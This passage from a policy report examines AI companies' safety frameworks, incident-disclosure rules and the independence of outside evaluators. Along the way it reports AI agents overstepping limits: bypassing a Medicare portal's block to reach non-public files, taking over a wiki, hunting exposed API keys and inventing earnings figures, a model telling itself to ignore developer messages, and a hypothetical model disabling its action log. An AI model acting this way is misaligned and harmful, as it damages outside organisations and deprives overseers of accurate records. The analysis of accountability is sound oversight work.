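External review was more common. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for promising annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for promising a review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, such as completing every required risk assessment, and not whether the assessments were right. OpenAI scored 50 per cent, mainly for outside checks of its security and safeguards. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish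 their findings without interference.

The study has a conflict of interest, which the researchers disclose. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third with 24 per cent. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal by several of the same researchers, so a company that manages risk well in some other way would lose marks. The researchers published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check how G42 was scored.

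More basically, the scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice can be better or worse. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a short report on a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing test results. A one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means very little. A zero for internal audit is more informative, because a company with a good audit department would have little reason not to mention it.

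### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power they used and how people use the product. In the 2025 edition, published that December, thirteen companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and the addition of companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each.

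Six companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35 |
| Meta | 21% | 31 |
| Google | 20% | 41 |
| Amazon | 18% | 39 |
| xAI | 16% | 14 |

The companies rank differently on the two scales, but the scores are not directly comparable. Google and Amazon disclosed more about their models than OpenAI did, although OpenAI had made much firmer promises about safety.

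IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. IBM sells mostly to other companies, which often want such information before they buy, and it doesn't compete to build the most capable model. Frontier developers have less to gain from disclosure. The researchers suggest that these companies publish enough to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to come first.

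### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Well before Anthropic dropped the pledge, it had allowed itself an exception. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

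Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over them. Instead, it committed to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the dangers of its models and the strength of its safeguards.

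Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. Supporters of flexible policies add that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, as Stelling and colleagues note. If a finding of "dangerous" automatically halts a project worth billions of dollars, the staff who write the assessment will feel pressure to reach a different conclusion.

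Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from it. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Other researchers have warned that if developers measure themselves against their rivals, one company's lower standards give the others an excuse to lower theirs.

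Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is good, but it supports a pause that ends when those rivals catch up. Under version 3.0, Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement because the leading companies keep their best models private for months.

Outsiders can check the new promise more easily than the old one. They can see whether Anthropic has published a risk report on time, but under the old promise they could not see whether its safeguards had fallen short of the level that required a pause. The reports also give critics an argument to examine, as METR did when it found part of the February report unconvincing. Readers may learn sooner that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic has promised less about how it will respond.

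Anthropic did explain the change publicly and at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained revisions at other companies.

### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters in early September, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki case did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

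OpenAI promised to share a framework "in upcoming weeks", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It met this loose deadline on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six incidents.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag model behaviour that the developers did not intend. Safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to disclose it publicly. According to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. They have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case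 but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

In one incident described in the six reports, a model searched public code for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for online services. When it still could not get the company earnings data it was looking for, it made the figures up. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it. OpenAI warned that the reports did not cover every known case or show how often models misbehave.

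The six-day and 12-day limits partly meet the standard for a testable promise, because they specify an act and a deadline. However, OpenAI's staff decide which cases to disclose and which deadline applies. An outsider who sees no report can't tell whether nothing happened, the investigation is continuing, or the company decided the case did not matter.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation when a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some of the information. The agent bypassed the block, opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had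 found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the Medicare site |
| August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its agents' activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
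| 15 September | Services Australia reports the breach to the national cyber security centre |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes its disclosure framework and six incident reports, none of them about Medicare |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to inform his government. The company also sent its notice to a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay.

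OpenAI notified the Australians 84 days after the breach. For at least 44 of those days, the company did not know what its agent had done. It found out in August and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell them, depending on the date it found out. A disclosure rule can shorten only this second delay. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely checks its records will rarely have anything to disclose, so a promise to report incidents does little unless the company also promises to look for them.

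The new framework might not have shortened the second delay either, because the breach involved another organisation and would probably have gone onto the track with no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the same of the Hugging Face intrusion. The framework thus sets firm deadlines for minor cases but none for the worst incident OpenAI has had. If the 12-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from the day of discovery, OpenAI would have had to publish by 17 September, six days before Albanese spoke.

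A company can have good reason to delay its full report on a complex case, since it has to establish what happened and should warn the victim before publicising a weakness in the victim's website. Neither reason justifies delaying a short warning to the victim. OpenAI's framework allows the company to issue an initial notice before an investigation ends but doesn't require it to. OpenAI could promise to contact an affected organisation's security staff within three days of finding evidence of a break-in, to announce the incident within 30 days, and to publish the details once the victim has fixed the weakness. A three-day limit is not unreasonable, since European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator.

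OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI has at least published time limits for reporting simpler cases, which readers can hold it to.

### What openness costs

Publishing everything would do harm, because a report that describes an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers, who may use it before the owner can respond. Security researchers have long delayed publication for this reason. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI company can similarly announce that an incident happened and withhold the details of how it was done for a fixed period.

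Many incident reports contain little that would help an attacker. For example, criminals were searching public code for exposed keys long before AI agents did. Test results can be more sensitive. If a company published the exact questions it uses to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, it could give some readers dangerous hints and let other developers train their models to pass. But it could still publish the score, the number of questions and the limit it had set in advance.

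Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish details of training data or methods. It is a much weaker reason not to publish descriptions of failures, because competitors would mostly learn how to avoid the same failures, and the public benefits if they do.

A company that discloses more than its competitors may also look worse than they do. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year, and one reports 30 while the other reports three. Anyone who counts the reports will think the more open company is ten times as dangerous. Journalists will have more to write about it, and customers may move to its secretive rival.

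Disclosure can increase a company's legal risk too. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", Reuters reported. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. A company that has published nothing about its testing gives prosecutors fewer statements to compare with its conduct. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that such commitments are meant to hold companies accountable in this way.

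Failing to disclose an incident is also risky for a company. Reuters notes that AI companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI's decision not to mention the wiki became a news story in itself and probably hurt the company more than an early report would have. But this risk deters concealment only if the company expects someone to find out. Outsiders can see the traces when an agent takes over a public website, but not when it misbehaves entirely on its developer's own computers.

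Common rules would reduce the penalty for openness, because every developer would have to report the same kinds of incident. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Companies could also report how much their agents were used. Thirty incidents in ten million hours of work suggest a safer system than three in 100,000 hours, but a reader who saw only the incident counts would conclude the opposite.

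## Who pays the evaluators and who controls their reports

An evaluator with good access can still give the public a misleading account if the company influences her report. Her independence depends on money, staff and editorial control. She is financially independent if nobody with a stake in the result can reward or punish her with money. The staff doing the work should have no shares in the company, no recent job there and no plans to get one. She has editorial control if she decides what the report says and whether to publish it.

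An evaluator can have financial independence or editorial control without having both. A university laboratory that works for free has no financial conflict, but it lacks editorial control if it needs the developer's approval to publish. A consulting firm that charges the developer a large fee may still have a contract that lets it publish whatever it likes.

### What happens when companies pay their overseers

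The best experiment on who should pay an overseer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have regular environmental audits. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

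Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The factories also polluted less, especially the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment.

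The trial is strong evidence that auditors report what their clients want when the clients hire and pay them. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show whether a common fund would work without the repeat measurements, which are much harder to arrange for AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but two evaluators who get different results from the same model may have tested it in different ways. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about how a model behaves in other settings. Gujarat also had a law requiring the audits and plenty of auditors to choose from, whereas most AI companies admit evaluators voluntarily and few organisations can do the work.

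Medicine has more evidence, though it is less clear-cut. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of medical research, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that were not. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

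The sponsored studies were as good as the others on most standard checks of method, so the difference may come from choices that these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Manufacturers may also sponsor studies mainly of products that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference without any bias.

The percentages do not apply to AI, but AI evaluations share the problem of who chooses the question. An evaluator can run every test honestly and still produce a flattering report if the developer decides which danger she looks for. It also helps to compare an evaluator's conclusions with her results, because the summary is the easiest part to soften.

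In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, tested institutional review boards that charge for their work. Investigators invented a company and a study of a surgical gel that doctors would pour into patients' abdomens, then sent the plan to three boards. Two rejected it as too risky. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously. Coast had rejected only one of 356 proposals in five years, according to figures presented to Congress. It closed soon after the test became public.

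Three boards are far too few to estimate how often such boards fail. All three charged fees, so the test does show that a paid overseer can refuse a client. However, a company needs only one lenient overseer. If each board has a two-in-three chance of rejecting a bad study, a company that tries three boards has about a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators can try several in the same way, and the public may never hear about the ones it rejected.

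### How AI evaluators get their money

METR depends on donations. Donors committed about $71 million over six months, according to an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face intrusion.

METR's donors include several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it also gets money from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and now refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. In an older post, its founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

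METR does accept free use of the companies' models, in what it calls "significant" amounts. Without it, METR would have to buy computing time with donations that now pay researchers. A developer that has never paid METR could therefore still hurt it financially by ending this free use. It could hurt METR even more by refusing access to unreleased models, which METR cannot buy anywhere.

Apollo Research usually asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that its pay never depends on the outcome, and that it doesn't take other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A reasonable argument for charging is that donors can lose interest, while developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford to pay for their own oversight.

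Banning pay that depends on the findings does not remove the financial pressure on evaluators. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and a harsh report creates a 30 per cent chance of losing the contract for the next three years. The report would cost the evaluator $1.8 million on average, nearly a year's fees, even if its pay does not depend on the findings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this problem with CNBC, asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

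The evaluators' letter of September 2026 tries to reduce this pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be confident that their funding will continue even if their findings embarrass the company, and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. The letter also says evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies they work inside.

Accenture does not appear to meet this last condition. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture also earns money by helping large businesses adopt Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A critical report by Faculty could therefore hurt sales in another part of Accenture and annoy a supplier that Accenture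 relies on.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". His staff may well be willing to criticise Anthropic, but they would be easier to trust if Accenture published the value of its business with Anthropic and kept the managers responsible for that business out of the evaluation. CNBC reports that Anthropic defended paying Accenture on the grounds that the work is urgent and there is no settled way to fund evaluators. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

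### Shares, takeovers and future jobs

An evaluator may gain more from being bought by a developer than from any fee. In summer 2026 OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, an interpretability company it later chose as one of its four evaluators. The price would have been more than $5 billion, four times Goodfire's valuation in February, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report by The Information. The two sides did not reach a deal, because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

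Goodfire's reasons for turning down so much money were commercial, though the refusal is also a sign that it values its freedom. OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's shareholders would gain at least $3.75 billion over the February valuation if they accepted one at the same price, so they have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. This is far too little to give Anthropic control, so Goodfire still meets the letter's condition that developers should not own or govern evaluators. But a Goodfire report on OpenAI should mention the investment, especially if it contains bad news that would help Anthropic.

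Developers may also want to buy other kinds of outside checker. OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. If the purchase goes through, Trail of Bits' experts might improve OpenAI's security, but they could no longer audit it as outsiders. Rival developers would probably hesitate to show them anything, so each such purchase leaves fewer qualified organisations for everyone else.

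Individual evaluators can have similar conflicts. Many people with the right skills used to work for the developers and may still hold shares in them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time after they leave. Anthropic's stock market listing will make selling easier once any restrictions on employees' sales expire. OpenAI is still private, so its former staff have fewer chances to sell.

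Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. This rule can leave a small organisation short of evaluators. If six of its 20 researchers still own shares in a developer they once worked for, only 14 can evaluate that developer's models. The other six could still explain to colleagues how the developer's systems work, as long as they did not help judge the results.

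An evaluator's hopes of a future job are harder to control than the shares she owns. If she hopes to work for a developer next year, she has nothing to disclose yet, and her employer may not know about her plans. Developers can offer much higher pay than a nonprofit, so such a job is tempting even to someone who would never take a bribe.

### Whether the nonprofits are too close to the industry

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) argues that most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members are less independent than they claim. Many belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

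One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. Hedley has advised OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who once advised Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the organisations that judged those companies. He applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which asks whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after learning the details.

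METR's rules partly address this criticism. They bar money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' staff, and METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to add that some donors have moved their shares in AI companies into charitable funds, and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is criticising the structure, not anybody's motives, and that the public must believe evaluators are independent for their work to carry weight.

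He is right that a charity between an investor and an evaluator doesn't remove the investor's influence. But he doesn't identify a report that an evaluator softened to please a donor, and it isn't obvious which way the donors would push. A donor who owns part of an AI company would gain from a reassuring report, while one who has spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity might prefer an alarming one. Many donors in this network gave money because they are worried, so a bias towards finding danger may be at least as likely as one towards reassurance.

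The stronger part of his criticism concerns how many independent opinions a developer gets. If two evaluators each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, and they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 9 per cent. If they share training and assumptions, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could be close to 30 per cent. A developer that invites three organisations from one network may therefore get fewer than three independent opinions. In their letter, the evaluators recognise part of the problem and ask developers to choose organisations with different viewpoints and let them explain where they disagree. A developer could also add a critic from outside the network, such as a specialist in consumer protection or labour rights who doubts that AI will escape human control but worries about other harms.

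### The negotiations over what evaluators may publish

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

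The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Both measures would weaken the evaluators' independence. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake to an evaluator if a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can work for only one developer depends much more on keeping that developer happy.

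Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not accurately characterise "all" of its discussions. Evaluators that had worked with it before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but Anthropic kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

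Neither answer directly contradicts the anonymous sources. Anthropic's terms a week later allowed METR to publish freely but required approval for the least trusted evaluators. OpenAI did not say how much it can remove as confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential in the ordinary sense, so a broad confidentiality clause could give the company almost as much power as a veto.

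The terms Anthropic finally gave METR are much narrower. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only customers' data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, and companies usually call their lawyers soon after a serious incident. METR may therefore be unable to see the messages that best show who knew what, and when.

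Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Those inspectors have public authority, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. But they generally keep their findings confidential, so METR is freer to inform the public, though it has much less power to make the company change.

Some redactions are harmless, but others remove information that readers need. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI tested the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and disclosed one material change to its review. It had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company responded to METR's request for clearer danger thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to delete the comparison because the company considers drafts confidential. METR did so and said that its conclusions had not changed.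 Readers still learned METR's opinion but lost some of the evidence about how OpenAI responds to criticism.

An evaluator may also soften a report without instruction from the company. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents affected their judgement about what to write and redact, according to Reuters.

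METR deserves credit for acknowledging the pressure it was under. Taking no money from OpenAI for this work did not protect it from that pressure, because it still needed OpenAI's permission to do further evaluations.

### An unfavourable finding under Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published rules on what an evaluator can say. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Anything Apollo learns only from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation (an attestation) or other proof.

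Suppose Apollo examines 12,000 of a model's attempts at tasks during training. In 240 of them, the model switched off a tool that records its actions, and it received a high score in 180 of these. An engineer tells Apollo that her team noticed the problem in March but kept training because a repair would have taken three weeks. Apollo writes:

> In 240 of 12,000 attempts, the model switched off the record of its actions. Training rewarded 180 of these attempts. Staff knew about this in March and continued in order to save three weeks.

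OpenAI cannot have the first two sentences deleted just for being embarrassing. It could ask Apollo to withhold the figures, arguing that they reveal confidential details of its training. Apollo could then say how omitting them affects the conclusion.

The last sentence rests on one conversation, so Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for proof in the records of how staff intervened in training, which OpenAI has agreed to provide. An entry from March that mentions the fault would show that somebody knew. It might not show why they carried on. If Apollo finds nothing, the published version might read:

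> Training sometimes rewarded the model for switching off the record of its actions. We have withheld the number of cases at OpenAI's request, so readers cannot judge how common this was. OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's statement about its response. We therefore reach no conclusion about when staff learned of the problem.

The rules protect findings about OpenAI's models better than findings about its managers. The unfavourable conclusion about the model stays in the report, but readers can't tell whether training rewarded the behaviour in 1.5 or 15 per cent of attempts, and they don't learn that staff may have known about it and carried on to save time.

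Attestation is meant to stop evaluators from publishing a serious accusation based on one remark, which would be unfair. The engineer may have misremembered the date, or may not know that her manager ordered a different repair in April. People would also soon stop talking to an evaluator who often published such accusations. The weakness of attestation is that the company under examination decides whether to confirm the accusation. A better rule would let Apollo publish a statement if two employees made it separately, with OpenAI's reply printed beside it. When exact figures are too sensitive, Apollo could give a range, such as "between 1 and 5 per cent".

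Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the company can ask to remove only three categories of information, and a similar remark by an employee would not fall into any of them unless it revealed legal advice or the model's architecture. METR would still want to check the story first, but it would not need Anthropic to agree that it was true.

Evaluators also need a way to report urgent findings before publication. In their letter, the evaluators ask for "prompt and unfiltered" communication with a company's board and other oversight bodies. In the example, while the two sides were still arguing about the report, Apollo could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee what the engineer said, and the committee could question the managers itself. The evaluators also ask for a time limit on redaction. Without one, a company that planned to launch a model in three weeks could spend ten weeks reviewing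 the report, using its right to remove secrets to keep the whole report from customers until after the launch.

### Ways to make evaluators more independent

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 came to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. A separate nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and the public.

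A common fund breaks the direct link between an evaluator's report and her next fee, as in Gujarat. But companies that can stop contributing whenever they like can still threaten the fund as a group, and they could also influence it through the people who run it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers themselves, should provide the initial funding. In 2017, the World Health Organization refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World because the tobacco company Philip Morris was paying for it. A fund for AI evaluation could face the same suspicion unless contributions were compulsory and the companies had no vote on appointments.

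Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, wants the government to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes a version of this idea. California's governor has signed two related bills, one of which creates a register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" to keep the developers' business.

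A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it does not stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed one. To prevent that, a public body or the common fund would have to assign the evaluators. This could be difficult while there are so few of them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a random draw would help little if only two organisations can do the job. A developer would also need time to check the security of an evaluator it did not choose. The assigning body could solve this by approving a small group in advance, drawing from it, and allowing each developer one objection.

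Financial auditing has more modest rules, most of which came after a scandal. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Koivula and Tlaie use the case to show how reluctant an auditor can be to upset a valuable client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then banned American auditors from selling several other kinds of service to companies they audit. It also required the lead audit partner to change every five years and put independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor, although the company still pays the auditor's fees.

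The same law has a cooling-off period. If a member of the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. An AI version could bar anyone who worked on an evaluation from joining the developer for 12 months. A much longer ban might do more harm than good, because evaluators want to hire people who understand the developers' systems, and few of those people would accept being shut out of the industry for three or four years.

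Rotating evaluators would limit how friendly they become with the staff, but a new team needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. Changing the people who lead the work while keeping the same organisation may be enough. A ban on other business with the developer is simpler to enforce, but it would exclude Accenture and probably most large consulting firms, which have far more staff than the nonprofits. A less drastic rule would cap the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one developer. International ethics rules for accountants treat a listed audit client as a problem when it provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees, and a small AI evaluator with three clients would exceed that limit.

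These remedies would have had very different effects on Faculty's work at Anthropic and METR's investigation at OpenAI:

| Remedy | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund that chooses and pays | Anthropic would no longer pay the evaluator or pick it | OpenAI would no longer pick the evaluator; METR took no fee anyway |
| 12-month cooling-off period | Staff could not move straight to Anthropic | Staff could not move straight to OpenAI |
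| Ban on other business | Accenture would have to give up the evaluation or its other work with Anthropic | Little or no effect |
| Legal duty to admit an evaluator after a serious incident | No effect on ordinary evaluations | A harsh report could not lead OpenAI to keep evaluators out next time |

The duty in the last row deals with the pressure that METR and Redwood described. Rules about fees do not help an organisation that charges nothing, and a promise of editorial control does little for an evaluator who expects to lose access if she uses it. If the law required developers to admit an evaluator after every serious incident, and someone other than the developer chose which one, the evaluator could write an unflattering report without worrying that the developer would shut her out afterwards.

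## How broken promises come to light and what follows

A promise restrains a company only if someone is likely to notice a breach and the company would then lose something. Suppose a developer has promised not to use a new agent internally until an outside evaluator has tested it, which will take a month. If the agent is worth $4 billion a year, breaking the promise gains the company about $330 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the resulting losses would have to exceed $3.3 billion to make the breach unprofitable. If the chance is one in two, losses of about $670 million are enough.

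Many managers keep their promises without weighing the risk of being caught and punished. But better detection can deter those who might break theirs as much as a much larger penalty would.

### Why employees usually know first

An evaluator sees the records she asks for, but the employees who ran the test know which records exist, which alarms their manager told them to ignore, and what people said in the meeting before the launch. At OpenAI, staff knew about the agents' improvised message board weeks before anyone at Hugging Face noticed an attack.

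Employees can also recognise a breach that looks like compliance on paper. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group compared OpenAI's safety framework with the model's safety report and argued that the company had left out safeguards its own rules required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It cited indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

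Outsiders could compare the two documents but could not check the internal judgement OpenAI's defence depended on. If those experts disagreed, an employee who had heard them would have known how firm the judgement was.

### Why employees keep quiet

AI companies require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover almost everything about the company that isn't public. A clause that stops an engineer from selling a training method to a rival may also stop her from telling a journalist that her team skipped a safety test.

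A 2016 federal statute limits confidentiality agreements by letting people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. But a company that breaks a voluntary safety promise may not have violated any law, so an employee who reports it can't be sure the statute protects her.

Shares give employees another reason to stay silent. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million in company shares and will receive another $2 million if she stays for two more years. She thinks that reporting a broken promise would give her a 50 per cent chance of being dismissed and would reduce the share price by 5 per cent. On average, reporting it would cost her $1 million in shares she never receives and $200,000 on those she already owns. A law against retaliation can protect her from losing shares through dismissal, but not from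 the fall in the share price.

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Those who signed also could not reveal that the agreement existed, which is partly why the practice had continued for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it dropped the terms after the report.

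### What SB 53 protects

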